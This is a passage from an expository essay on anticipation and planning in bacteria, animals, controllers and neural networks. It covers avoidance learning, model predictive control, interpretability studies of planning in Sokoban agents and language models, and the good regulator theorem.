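The most awkward evidence comes from Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*. They worked out which genes *E. coli* should turn on early if it prepares for the order in which it meets seven nutrients in the gut, and found 67 per cent agreement. Some agreement would occur by chance, since a gene's activity can only rise, fall or stay the same. Galactose comes before maltose in the gut, so it was expected to turn the maltose genes up, but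 it turned them down.

Rai and colleagues then used a chemical to cause random mutations and found cells in which galactose increased the expression of those genes. These cells were 12 to 20 per cent less fit than their parent strain, and the team thinks this is why evolution never produced the link. That may be right, but the lower fitness could also come from other harmful mutations caused by the chemical, or from changes to *crp*, one of the genes responsible, which controls many others. They also describe the cell as capable of "positive or negative" anticipation. If both a rise and a fall in expression count, almost any response to galactose would support the theory.

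The yeast experiments seem the most convincing because they show a large benefit in the natural order and identify genes that don't help against the cue itself. *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections* (Brunke and Hube, 2014) suggests a way to find other cases. A microbe may turn on a system for collecting iron while iron is still plentiful, which makes sense only if its current conditions signal that iron will soon be scarce.

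### Short days and the coming winter

Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, can divide every five or six hours, so many generations separate a cell that meets the first short days of autumn from its descendants in midwinter. Yet Jabbur, Bratton and Johnson (2024) found in *Bacteria can anticipate the seasons* that day length affects how well these bacteria survive cold.

Researchers kept *Synechococcus elongatus* at a constant 30 °C for eight days, with 8, 12 or 16 hours of light a day, and then put the cells on ice. Two to three times as many cells survived after 8-hour days as after 12- or 16-hour days. The cells had not been cold before the test, so they could not have been correcting for cold. When the researchers deleted the three genes of the cells' daily clock, the difference in survival disappeared.

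The team also tested three brightnesses to check whether the cells were responding to the amount of light they received. Cells from short days survived better than cells from long days at each brightness, so day length itself mattered. Short days changed the fats in the cell membranes much as a day at 20 °C does. One short day did not improve survival, and the full effect took at least four short days, or about three generations.

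In nature, days shorten one to two months before temperatures fall. Jabbur and colleagues warn that a warming climate is changing the relation between day length and temperature. Cyanobacteria may evolve fast enough to adapt, but organisms with longer generations may keep preparing at the wrong time. *Could photoperiodic responses have evolved before the emergence of circadian clocks?*, a follow-up article, points out that researchers have studied the response in only one bacterial species and do not yet know its mechanism. A substance that builds up during the light or the dark could act as an "hourglass", measuring day length without a circadian clock.

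Some populations adapt to a schedule without a separate warning sign. In the experiments in *Trusting the hand that feeds*, microbe populations evolved to suit a regular timetable of fresh food. In such cases an analyst can change the timetable and see whether the old rhythm continues.

Other cases are close to ordinary feedback. The bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* gathers into spore-bearing clumps when food runs out. *The cognitive cell* describes evidence that a drop in nutrients is enough to start this, and that the process stops if nutrients increase again. If the controlled variable is the supply of nutrients, the cells are responding to a disturbance that has already begun, as a controller with derivative action does, but if it is survival during starvation, they are acting in advance.

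### Learned warning signs

An animal can learn during its own life that a cue precedes harm. In the early 1950s the psychologists Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne put dogs in a box with a barrier across the middle. A signal came on, and ten seconds later the floor on the dog's side gave a strong electric shock. At first the dogs scrambled over the barrier after the shock had begun, but after some trials they jumped at the signal and avoided the shock. When the experimenters disconnected the shock, many dogs kept jumping for hundreds of trials.

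This was puzzling for theories in which animals repeat whatever brings a reward, because nothing happens after a successful jump. The psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer had proposed an answer in 1947, now called two-factor theory. The animal first learns to fear the signal because shock has followed it, much as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a sound that preceded food. It then learns to jump because jumping ends the signal, and with it the fear.

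If Mowrer was right, the dog does not need to represent the shock it avoids. The jump comes before the shock, but it is also feedback control of fear, which has already risen when the dog jumps. Shivering set off by cold skin is likewise both feedback control and action in advance.

Later experiments challenged Mowrer's theory. Leon Kamin and colleagues measured rats' fear of a signal by how much it disturbed them while they pressed a lever for food. Rats that had avoided the shock 27 times in a row feared the signal less than rats that had avoided it nine times, although the more practised rats still avoided the shock reliably. Murray Sidman trained rats without a signal. Shocks came at regular intervals unless the rat pressed a lever, and each press postponed the next shock. Defenders of Mowrer could reply that the time since the last press had become the signal. In 1966 Richard Herrnstein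 and Philip Hineline gave shocks at irregular times, and pressing only made them less frequent. Most of their rats still learned to press.

Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed in 1973 that the animal expects a shock if it stays and none if it jumps, and prefers no shock. On this account, the animal simply compares predicted results. Watching a dog jump at a signal does not show which of the two theories is right, since both predict the jump.

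In either case, the animal usually needs earlier experience of the harm, or of something like it. The signal in the box frightens the animal only after shocks have followed it. Ashby's poisoners also rely on this when they make the first dose fatal.

Robert Bolles argued in 1970 that wild animals could not learn most of their defences this way, because few prey survive enough attacks. He thought they rely largely on inherited reactions such as fleeing and freezing. This would explain why a rat learns to run from a signal in a few trials but may need hundreds to learn to press a lever.

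An animal can also learn from another's experience. Susan Mineka and Michael Cook took laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes and showed them videos of other monkeys reacting to snakes with alarm. The observers became afraid of snakes. When the researchers edited the videos so that the monkeys seemed alarmed by flowers, the observers did not learn to fear flowers. Monkeys seem to learn to fear snakes more easily because snakes were dangerous to their ancestors.

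### Leading without a forecast

So far, each cue has been a separate event that comes before the harm. In 2000 the physicist Henning Voss described a stranger possibility, in which one system runs ahead of another that drives it. In one version, a leading system x responds to its own state from a time d earlier, and a follower y receives the leader's present state:

x′(t) = −a x(t) + f(x(t − d))

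y′(t) = −a y(t) + f(x(t))

Here a is a positive constant and f can be any function, including one that makes x chaotic, so that its path looks irregular and tiny differences between starting points grow quickly. To see what happens, compare the leader now with the follower a time d ago. The terms in f are then identical and cancel, which leaves

gap′ = −a × gap, where gap = x(t) − y(t − d)

The gap shrinks to zero from any starting value. After that, y(t) equals x(t + d), so the follower does now what the leader will do a time d later. Voss called this anticipating synchronization and later showed it in electronic circuits.

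The leader's present state affects the follower at once but affects the leader itself only after the delay d. The follower runs ahead of the leader because it gets the same information by a shorter route, as the heater does through the barometer. It also shares the heater's limit, so if something outside disturbs the leader, the follower cannot respond before the disturbance happens.

In 2010, the cognitive scientists Nigel Stepp and Michael Turvey generalized from such systems and suggested that much of what looks like prediction in animals is strong anticipation, which arises from how a system and its surroundings are coupled. The mathematician Daniel Dubois had distinguished this from weak anticipation, which relies on a model that predicts the future. In an experiment by Stepp, people followed a chaotically moving target on a screen that showed their own movements after a short delay,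 and they tended to move ahead of the target.

Catching a ball is a well-known everyday example. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman considered a fielder who watches a ball coming straight toward him. The tangent of the angle at which he looks up is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from him. Without air resistance, this tangent rises at a constant rate if he is standing where the ball will land, more and more slowly if he is too far back, and faster and faster if he is too close.

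Suppose the ball leaves the bat at 15 m/s horizontally and 19.6 m/s upward, so it lands 60 metres away after four seconds. The tangent then changes as follows for fielders at three distances.

| Seconds after the hit | Fielder at 50 m | Fielder at 60 m | Fielder at 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 2.94 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

A fielder can therefore reach the ball without working out where it will land. He runs back when the number's rise speeds up and forward when it slows down. If he runs at a speed that keeps the rise steady, he and the ball arrive together.

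Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed fielders in the 1990s and found that they ran roughly this way. The fielders reached the landing place at about the same time as the ball, whereas fielders who had calculated it would be expected to hurry there and wait. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tested the idea in virtual reality in 2009 by changing the path of the ball during its flight. The fielders' movements matched Chapman's rule better than they matched a prediction of the landing point.

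Chapman's rule does not explain everything fielders do. Other researchers have proposed different visual rules, especially for balls hit to one side. Good players sometimes turn away from a long hit, run, and look for the ball again later. They cannot correct a visual error while looking away, so they must be using some estimate of where the ball is going.

The running fielder is closer to feedback control than to a cue-triggered response, because he corrects a measured quantity throughout. His corrections are action in advance because of the quantity he measures. The way the angle is changing shows how far from the ball he will end up, so he can prevent the miss.

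### The reply that a model is there in another form

Many theorists would say that these systems do have models. Voss's follower contains the same constant a and function f as the leader, and if they differed much, the follower's state would no longer match the leader's future state accurately. Chapman's rule works because gravity accelerates the ball downward at a constant rate, so the rule has that fact built in. Tagkopoulos and colleagues similarly write that microbial gene networks may be "the physical instantiation of this probabilistic model".

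This reply is partly right. Each of these systems has a structure that matches a regularity in its surroundings, and each fails when that regularity changes. An engineer who took apart Voss's follower could learn how the leader behaves. But if such a match counts as a model, then the barometer rule has a model too, and so does a key, whose shape matches a lock.

Planning needs a model in the narrower sense, one that predicts the results of different actions. The link in *E. coli* produces one response to warmth and cannot represent what would happen if the cell kept its oxygen genes on. Chapman's rule gives the fielder a direction to run, but does not predict whether he could reach the ball in time. Voss's follower comes closest to planning, because a larger system could use its output as a forecast, but the follower has no actions to compare.

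Critics of strong anticipation therefore have a good case that these systems contain information about the future. Its defenders also have a good case that nothing in the systems uses that information to choose among alternatives, and their point is more useful for judging how a system will respond to a new threat.

### Breaking the link

An analyst can test for this grade by separating the cue from the threat. In the house, the analyst could put the barometer in a box and pump out some of the air on a mild day, or wait for cold that arrives without a fall in pressure. The results would distinguish the barometer rule from the other two ways of running the heater.

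| What happens | Thermostat at 20 °C | Thermostat at 22 °C | Barometer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure falls, then the cold front arrives | Falls below 18 °C after 2.2 hours | Stays at 18 °C or above | Stays at 18 °C or above |
| Pressure falls, no cold follows | No change | No change | Room heats to 22 °C |
| Cold arrives, pressure has not fallen | Falls below 18 °C after 2.2 hours | Stays at 18 °C or above | Falls below 18 °C after 2.2 hours |

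A cue-triggered system fails this test in two ways. It responds to the cue even when the response is useless or harmful, as *E. coli* did when it turned down its oxygen genes in oxygen-rich water, and it does nothing when the threat comes without the cue. The duration of the mistake is also informative. The bacteria took dozens of generations to weaken the link between cue and response, and many of Solomon's dogs were still jumping long after the shocks had ended.

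A dog that always jumps at the signal never finds out that the shock is off, so it might keep jumping even if it were planning carefully. Experimenters can give it the chance to find out by holding it, during the signal, on the side where it used to be shocked, without shocking it. If it still jumps every time after many such trials, that is better evidence of a fixed habit or a lasting fear.

The other test is a new threat with no familiar cue. The system must still have some information about the threat, because no system can act in advance without it. If a notice on the door announces that the gas company will cut off the supply tomorrow, a resident who has never lost the gas before can heat the house tonight, but the barometer rule will do nothing because nobody built a link from notices to the heater. For an animal, the equivalent is a danger that it could work out by combining things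 it already knows.

New threats sometimes share a cue with old ones. Many animals flee from anything that quickly grows larger in their view, which works against hawks and may also work against a thrown stone. But the old response can be wrong for the new threat. For example, a hedgehog rolls into a ball in front of a car, just as it does when a fox approaches.

This grade therefore covers only threats that have recurred in the history of the lineage, the individual or the designer, and new ones that happen to share a cue with them and call for the same response. Wine yeast survives oxidative stress because its ancestors did, and the barometer rule works because its owner knew about cold fronts. Even a recurring threat may take a long time to produce a response. When Charles Darwin visited the Galápagos in 1835, the birds were still not wary, although buccaneers and whalers had been calling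 there for about 150 years and sailors often killed birds. He found a gun almost unnecessary, and used the muzzle of his to push a hawk off a branch.

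## Testing whether a system plans with a model

A resident who heats the house tonight because the gas company will cut off the supply tomorrow is planning. Planning requires a model and a way of choosing actions based on its predictions, and a system can have a model without using it to choose.

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) distinguishes a forward model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, from a policy, which predicts an action from the agent's observations and task. A model that predicts only how the world develops by itself, as a weather forecast does, is not enough for planning because its prediction is the same whatever the agent does.

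An agent can use a forward model either when it acts or earlier, to simulate experience for training a policy. After that training, the agent no longer needs the model. The barometer rule is similar, since its owner compared schedules only once.

### How a planner heats the house

Engineers in the oil industry developed model predictive control in the 1970s, and it is the clearest case of planning in a machine. The controller repeats four steps:

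1. Measure the present state.
2. Use the model to predict where a sequence of future actions would lead, up to the horizon.
3. Find the sequence that best meets the aim without breaking any limit.
4. Carry out only the first action of that sequence, then return to step 1.

In the house, the limits are the target set of 18 to 22 °C and the heater's range of 0 to 2.5 °C per hour. Suppose the planner decides every six minutes. Its model is the house's equation, which for one step becomes

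T after the step = E + (T − E) × e^(−0.01), where E = To + 10h

E is the temperature the house would eventually settle at. The aim is to hold 20 °C unless that would take the room out of the target set within the horizon, and in that case to leave 20 °C as late as possible.

The forecast gives 10 °C until the front arrives, then −15 °C for four hours. The heater must run at full power throughout the front, so the planner only has to choose when to start it. These are its predictions for five starting times.

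| Full power begins | Room when the front arrives | Room when the front leaves |
|---|---|---|
| When the front arrives | 20.0 °C | 16.7 °C |
| 0.5 hours before | 20.7 °C | 17.2 °C |
| 1 hour before | 21.4 °C | 17.7 °C |
| 1.4 hours before | 22.0 °C | 18.0 °C |
| 1.5 hours before | 22.1 °C | 18.1 °C |

The room is too warm if the heating starts 1.5 hours ahead and too cold if it starts an hour ahead. The planner starts it 1.4 hours ahead, although nobody gave it that figure.

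A six-hour horizon contains 60 steps, so even a heater with only two settings would allow about a billion billion schedules. Because the temperature responds in proportion to heating, standard optimisation methods can find the best schedule without trying them all. They still compare alternatives, since they calculate how each change to the schedule would alter the result.

With a one-hour horizon, the same planner fails. An hour before the front arrives, its predictions stop at the moment of arrival. When the front arrives, the planner predicts 19.0 °C an hour later, which is inside the target set. It first predicts a temperature outside the set about 1.2 hours after the front arrives, when the heater is already at full power, and the room falls to 16.7 °C, as it did under an ordinary thermostat. A three-hour horizon helps only slightly. The planner starts preparing about 20 minutes before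 the front arrives, and the room falls to 17.0 °C. To start in time, the planner needs a horizon of 5.4 hours, which covers the 1.4 hours of preparation and the four hours of cold.

The fourth step makes the planner a feedback controller as well. If a guest leaves a window open, the next measurement shows it and the planner revises its schedule. But measuring can't correct every mistake. If the front arrives half an hour early, the heater has had only 0.9 hours to run, and the room drops below 18 °C about half an hour before the cold ends. A careful designer would add a margin for bad forecasts, giving the planner a standing reserve.

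A planner with a model can prepare for a threat that has never occurred. Suppose the gas company gives notice that it will cut off the gas for three and a half hours on a 10 °C day. The planner sets the heater's upper limit to zero for those hours and recalculates. The room must be at about 21.4 °C when the gas stops, so heating has to start just under an hour before. This needs no new rule, but someone has to enter the time of the cut.

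### A trial in Prague

In 2011 Jan Široký, Frauke Oldewurtel and colleagues reported a two-month trial of model predictive control in a university building in Prague. The planner used weather forecasts to set the temperature of the heating water. The building used 15 to 28 per cent less energy with the planner than with a heating curve, a fixed rule that sets the water temperature from the current outdoor temperature. The saving depended mainly on the building's insulation and the weather.

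This is good evidence that planning works in a real building, but foresight may not explain all of the energy saving. A controller that keeps rooms closer to their lower limit uses less energy even without a forecast. Running the same planner with a forecast of unchanged weather would separate the two effects.

David Sturzenegger and colleagues later ran a planner for seven months in an occupied Swiss office building. It controlled the building reliably and kept it comfortable, but they concluded that for similar buildings the savings alone would probably not cover the cost of setting it up. Simple thermostats are still so common partly because a planner needs someone to build and maintain its model.

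### Rosen's and Dennett's schemes

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen defined foresight more broadly in *Anticipatory Systems* (1985). He described an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself or its environment and changes its present state according to what the model predicts for a later time. For example, someone who meets a bear on a forest path leaves because he foresees what would happen if he stayed.

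Rosen's definition of anticipation includes organisms that don't think. Some simple organisms move toward darkness, which doesn't benefit them directly but tends to go with moisture and an absence of predators that hunt by sight. Rosen regarded this link between darkness and safety as a built-in model. By that standard, *E. coli* is anticipatory when warmth turns down its oxygen genes, and so is the barometer rule. His definition helps identify action in advance, but it can't identify planning because it doesn't require a comparison between actions.

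The philosopher Daniel Dennett sorts creatures by how they test possible behaviours. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection removes those whose behaviour is wrong. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat the ones that bring a reward. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first try actions out in an inner model of the environment, so they can reject a dangerous action without taking it. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools and ideas that others have made.

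Only Popperian and Gregorian creatures could avoid a new danger by foreseeing it, since a Skinnerian creature has to survive its first mistake. But the ladder is less useful for judging a particular system. The planner in the heated house tests actions in a model but learns nothing from reward, so it skips the Skinnerian rung. The ladder also ranks whole creatures, although the same creature meets some threats by planning and others by reflex. And it gives no test for recognising a Popperian creature. Avoiding a danger on the first encounter isn't enough, because an inherited response to a cue can produce that too.

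### Does the animal still work for food it no longer wants?

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a test of whether rats act on a prediction of what their actions will lead to. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. Then, with the lever absent, they made one kind repellent by following it with an injection that causes nausea. When the lever came back, rats that had turned against the pellets they used to earn pressed less than rats that had turned against the free ones.

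The lever produced no pellets during the final test, so the rats could not learn then that pressing now brought a repellent pellet. A fixed link from the sight of the lever to pressing would not have changed, since no rat had ever pressed the lever and then received one. The result therefore rules out a pure habit.

Adams found a year later that the effect disappeared with practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets still pressed less after the food became repellent, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. The same animal can therefore move from acting on an expected result to acting on a cue, so a test early in training may not predict its later behaviour.

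The test can wrongly suggest that a rat plans, or fail to detect that it does. A rat may press less just because the lever reminds it of food that now disgusts it, without predicting what pressing would do. The control group reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since only the earned pellets were linked to the lever. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine also found that a rat may have to taste the devalued food again before it presses less. A rat that keeps pressing may therefore have an accurate model of the lever but not yet have updated how much it values the food.

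### The two-step choice task

Nathaniel Daw, Samuel Gershman and colleagues introduced a more complicated test for people in 2011. A volunteer chooses between two pictures. Picture 1 leads to room A 70 per cent of the time and to room B otherwise, and picture 2 does the reverse. Each room is another set of pictures on a screen, where the volunteer makes a second choice that may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so volunteers do better if they keep learning.

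The informative trials are those where a picture leads to its less likely room. Suppose picture 1 leads to room B, which happens 30 per cent of the time, and the volunteer wins there. Someone who repeats whatever choice won will choose picture 1 again. Someone who uses a model of the task will choose picture 2, because it leads to room B 70 per cent of the time. The volunteers' choices showed a mixture of both patterns.

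A learner without a forward model can also produce the second pattern. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out in 2015 that, after long practice, a win in room B can itself become a cue for choosing picture 2. The test can also misclassify people who do plan. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that volunteers who received fuller instructions relied almost entirely on a model. Some people who seemed to be repeating rewarded choices had probably been planning with a mistaken idea of the task.

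### Detours and inferred dangers

A detour tests whether an animal can combine things it knows in a new way. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik trained rats in a maze with three routes to food, each longer than the last. The first two shared a final stretch. When a barrier blocked the first route near its start, the rats took the second. When the experimenters moved the barrier to the shared stretch, most rats backed out and went straight to the third route, although they had always preferred the second to the third.

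A fixed order of preference would have sent the rats down the second route. But they did much worse in a version of the maze with high walls, so in the open maze they may have been relying partly on what they could see.

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* demonstrate detours even more clearly, but their behavior is harder to interpret. Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson placed spiders on a platform from which they could see prey and two winding walkways, only one of which led to it. The spiders looked around, climbed down to a place where they could no longer see the prey, and usually took the correct walkway. Tarsitano later studied their eye movements and found that they tended to follow a walkway with their gaze and turn back on reaching a gap. This would leave them looking at the complete route without having compared the two. The spiders choose before they walk, as they would if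 they were planning, but a fairly simple rule for looking may be enough to produce the choice.

The equivalent test for dangers is whether an animal fears something that has never come before harm. In 1939 Wilfred Brogden repeatedly presented dogs with a bell and a light together. He then followed the light alone with a shock to the paw until the dogs raised the paw at the light. Many of them also raised it at the bell, which had never come before a shock, so they could not have learned this by experiencing the bell followed by a shock. But the light may have reminded the dogs of the bell during the shocks, and they would then have linked both the light and the bell to the shock. In that case they could have responded to the bell in the test without inferring anything.

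An analyst can reduce the risk of mistaking a learned association for planning by making the right response depend on the details of the new danger. If a resident fills buckets when a notice says the water will be shut off, and heats the house when it says the gas will be, this behavior is harder to explain by a general association between notices and trouble.

### Between a cue and a plan

Some systems pass one of these tests and fail another. Peter Dayan described such a case in 1993, the successor representation. For each place s, the system stores how often it expects to visit every other place s′ later on, with distant visits counting less. Call this number M(s, s′), and let R(s′) be how good or bad it is to be at s′. The value of s is then

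V(s) = the sum, over all s′, of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

The system learns M from experience and never simulates a journey. In an invented example, an animal at a fork has learned that the left path ends at the pond 80 per cent of the time and at the barn 20 per cent, and that the right path ends at the barn 90 per cent of the time and at the pond 10 per cent. The food at the pond is worth 10 and the food at the barn 6. The left path is therefore worth 9.2 on average and the right path 6.4, so the animal goes left.

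If it then smells a fox at the pond, the pond's value might fall to −20. The left path is now worth −14.8 and the right path 3.4, so the animal goes right the next time it comes to the fork. It has avoided a danger it never met on that path, which a fixed link from the fork to turning left couldn't do.

Suppose a fallen tree diverts the right path to the pond, and the animal has seen this from a hill without walking the path. A planner would combine this with its knowledge that the fox is at the pond, and avoid both paths. An animal using the successor representation would still have the right path stored as leading to the barn, so it would take that path and meet the fox. It could correct the stored numbers only by walking the path or by replaying the change in an internal simulation, and the simulation would bring it closer to planning.

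In 2017 Ida Momennejad, Evan Russek and colleagues tested how people adapt when rewards change and when the connections between states change. The volunteers adapted better to changed rewards. A full planner should adapt equally well to both, while a system that relies only on a successor representation should not adapt to changed connections at all. The volunteers partly did, so they probably used a combination of the two.

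Devaluation changes only what an outcome is worth, so it cannot distinguish this grade from planning, but tests with detours or changed connections can. When facing threats, a system of this grade can use what it learns about a familiar destination becoming dangerous, but working out that a familiar action now leads somewhere dangerous requires planning.

### A network that learned to plan boxes

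All these tests work from outside the system, but researchers can also read and change the internal activity of an artificial neural network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

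The network learned only from reward, and its designers gave it no separate model of the game, but it repeats its internal calculations several times before each move. Earlier researchers had noticed that it solved more puzzles if they made it wait first, but extra time could conceivably also help a system that relies on elaborate habits. Bush and colleagues therefore counted an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts because of them.

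The first test used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of a network's activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another did the same for box pushes. The simplest probes had only 160 weights, too few to compute much on their own, but they did far better than probes given only the board. The network's activity therefore contained information about the agent's later moves.

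The probes' combined predictions formed connected routes. Several routes grew at once, some forward from boxes and others backward from targets. When a promising route turned out to be blocked, the decoded plan changed to a longer one. Forcing the agent to stand still for five steps made the decoded plans match its later behaviour more closely.

To test whether the plans affected the agent's behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They changed the activity at certain squares so that it encoded the long route. When they did this in the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 per cent of the first set and pushed the box along it in 80.6 per cent of the second. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded in 28 per cent and 4 per cent, although the 28 per cent figure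 varied widely between runs.

This is strong evidence for the first and third conditions. The evidence for the second, that the network evaluates its plans, was mostly a set of examples. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines how plans change in a similar network. It reports 59 channels whose activity stores future moves, and weights that extend a route one square at a time. These weights encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a forward model. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases its last few steps so that an alternative can grow. Stronger routes also suppress weaker ones.

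Preventing the 59 planning channels from carrying information from one step to the next lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Since the second group was smaller, the team also tested a random 37 of the planning channels, and the share still fell by 41.3 per cent.

In these networks, routes compete and obstacles count against them, which comes close to comparing predicted results. The networks seem to plan, although their training gave them no explicit model. However, they do so in Sokoban, on a small board where they can see every wall and box and nothing new can enter, so their success is little evidence of an ability to foresee threats. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent could learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

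### Language models and the next word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It could do this without preparing for later tokens, so researchers have looked for signs that it does prepare. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) warn that being able to read a future word from a model's activity is not enough to show that the model plans. For example, if a model only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, its later tokens are easy to predict even though it isn't planning them.

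Researchers who tested the Qwen-3 family of language models require two things of a model's internal representation of a future word. It must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning, and to write earlier words that lead up to it, which they call backward planning. Their simplest test is a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". The version with 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, usually chose "an" correctly, while versions with fewer than two billion always wrote "a". Switching off the internal features for "accountant" made the larger model less likely to write "an".

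Rhyme requires looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen describe an earlier result in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a line about grabbing a carrot with one about a starving rabbit. Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When researchers steered the model towards a different end word in 25 poems, it ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time and changed the earlier words to fit.

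The Qwen models showed less planning. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger versions rhyme with the new sound about 40 per cent of the time, so there was some planning. But the words leading up to the rhyme did not make the new sound easier to reach. In prose, features for a coming word sometimes produced a whole fitting phrase, such as "in the night".

Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that a probe can detect information a model isn't using. They trained probes on models from three families, Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In the largest model of each family, the probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at that point with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3 27B changed its rhyme substantially, in 63 per cent of samples at the best layer. The other models took their rhyme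 from the last word of the first line, which was still available to them. The test used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63 per cent is a rough figure.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises a different problem with probes. Researchers trained a small network to predict legal moves in Othello, then used probes to recover the whole board from its activity. Because the probes were not linear, they might have worked out the board from the moves instead of finding it in the network. Editing the network's internal board did change its moves, which is stronger evidence that the network represents the board. But the board is only part of a model, and this result doesn't show that the network uses it to compare moves.

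A model's written reasoning isn't decisive evidence of planning either. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives an example in which a model playing a game on a three-by-three grid wrote out what its opponent would have to do next and chose the best move, but misdescribed the pieces on the board in the same passage. It may have picked the move by recognising a pattern and written the look-ahead separately.

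Preparing for a word also differs from the planning in the heated house, because a system can work toward one goal word without having compared it with any other. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models encode answers other than the one they give, more or less strongly depending on the task and the model. To test whether a model compares these alternatives, researchers would have to change the predicted result of one and see whether the model switches to another. The models in these experiments are also small compared with the leading systems of 2026. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, so their negative results are weak evidence about larger models.

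### Whether agency begins with looking ahead

Some theorists would use planning to mark where agency itself begins. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, start from the free energy principle, an account of how living things persist that Karl Friston developed. Variational free energy F measures how badly a model m fits what a system observes, o:

F = −log P(o | m) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o, m)]

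The first term is large when the observation is improbable under the model. The second measures how far the system's estimate Q of the hidden state s is from the best estimate the model allows. A system can lower F by revising its estimate, or by acting so that it observes what its model predicts.

On this account, many things can be described as lowering free energy at the present moment, including a cooling cup of tea and natural selection. Agents of the stronger kind lower *expected* free energy, which is the expected cost of an action minus the information they expect to gain from it. To do this, a system needs a model that includes its own actions as causes and extends into the future, a property called temporal depth. Unlike the tea, a person who adds cold milk to it because she predicts that it would otherwise burn her has such a model.

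The distinction is close to the one between feedback control and planning. Anticipatory behaviour alone does not show temporal depth, although Beni and Friston sometimes treat it as a sign of it. The bacteria that prepare for a loss of oxygen do so without any model of their own choices.

Horibe and Suzuki (2025) point out in *Agency at the Interface* that even a simple feedback system can be described mathematically as making inferences with a model, and that this model may exist only in the observer's description. They mention Braitenberg vehicles, imaginary carts whose light sensors connect directly to their wheels. One of these carts can seem to seek a lamp, though nothing in it represents lamps. To use temporal depth as a criterion, an analyst has to find it in the system itself, for example by changing the internal plan, as the Sokoban researchers did.

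Others hold that feedback is enough for agency. *Feedback is central to agency* describes an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour, so that the whole system moves toward a target in many different environments. On this view, model predictive control is a powerful special case. When it is used to drive a car, the search for a good plan is one adaptive process, and driving according to that plan is another around it. The essay's best example against making planning the criterion is a tree, which adapts its growth to its surroundings but, as far as anyone knows, doesn't search through possible futures.

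Both sides have a case about which systems deserve the word "agent", and the choice is partly one of vocabulary. Beni and Friston's criterion is more useful for identifying which systems can act against a threat that neither they nor their ancestors have met. A tree, for example, can regrow a branch that someone has sawn off, but it can't use advance information, such as the fact that someone has bought a saw, to prepare for the damage.

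## What successful steering proves about an internal model

The tests for planning all involve interfering with a system, for example by moving a barrier or editing a network's activity. Suppose a judge can only watch a house stay between 18 and 22 °C all winter. Several theorems link successful regulation to an internal model, but what the judge can infer from the temperature record depends on how each theorem defines "model", and some of the definitions are so broad that a doorstop satisfies them.

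### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, set out to prove that regulating a system requires making a model of it. They hoped the proof would reassure engineers that their models were not a waste of time and give the study of the brain a theoretical basis.

In their setup, the system produces an event s, the regulator responds with an event r, and the two together determine the outcome. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response to each event. The best regulators minimize the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are and is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

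Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same event. Suppose the weather is mild half the time and cold the other half. In mild weather the room is always at 20 °C. In cold weather the regulator picks at random between two heater settings, one of which gives 20 °C and the other 17 °C. The room is then at 20 °C three quarters of the time, and the entropy of its temperature is 0.81 bits. Using the 20 °C setting more often would reduce the entropy, so this regulator is not one of the best. The same argument excludes any regulator whose responses to one event lead to different outcomes. If the responses all lead to the same outcome, dropping all but one makes the regulator simpler without changing the outcome.

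The title of Conant and Ashby's paper claims more than their theorem proves. A house might have a gas heater and an electric heater that warm it equally well, and a controller that tosses a coin to choose between them. This controller regulates as well as any other, but it does not give a fixed response to each event. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such cases and call them unnecessarily complex. The theorem therefore covers only some good regulators, as the mathematician John Baez and the AI researcher John Wentworth noted in blog posts in 2016 and 2021.

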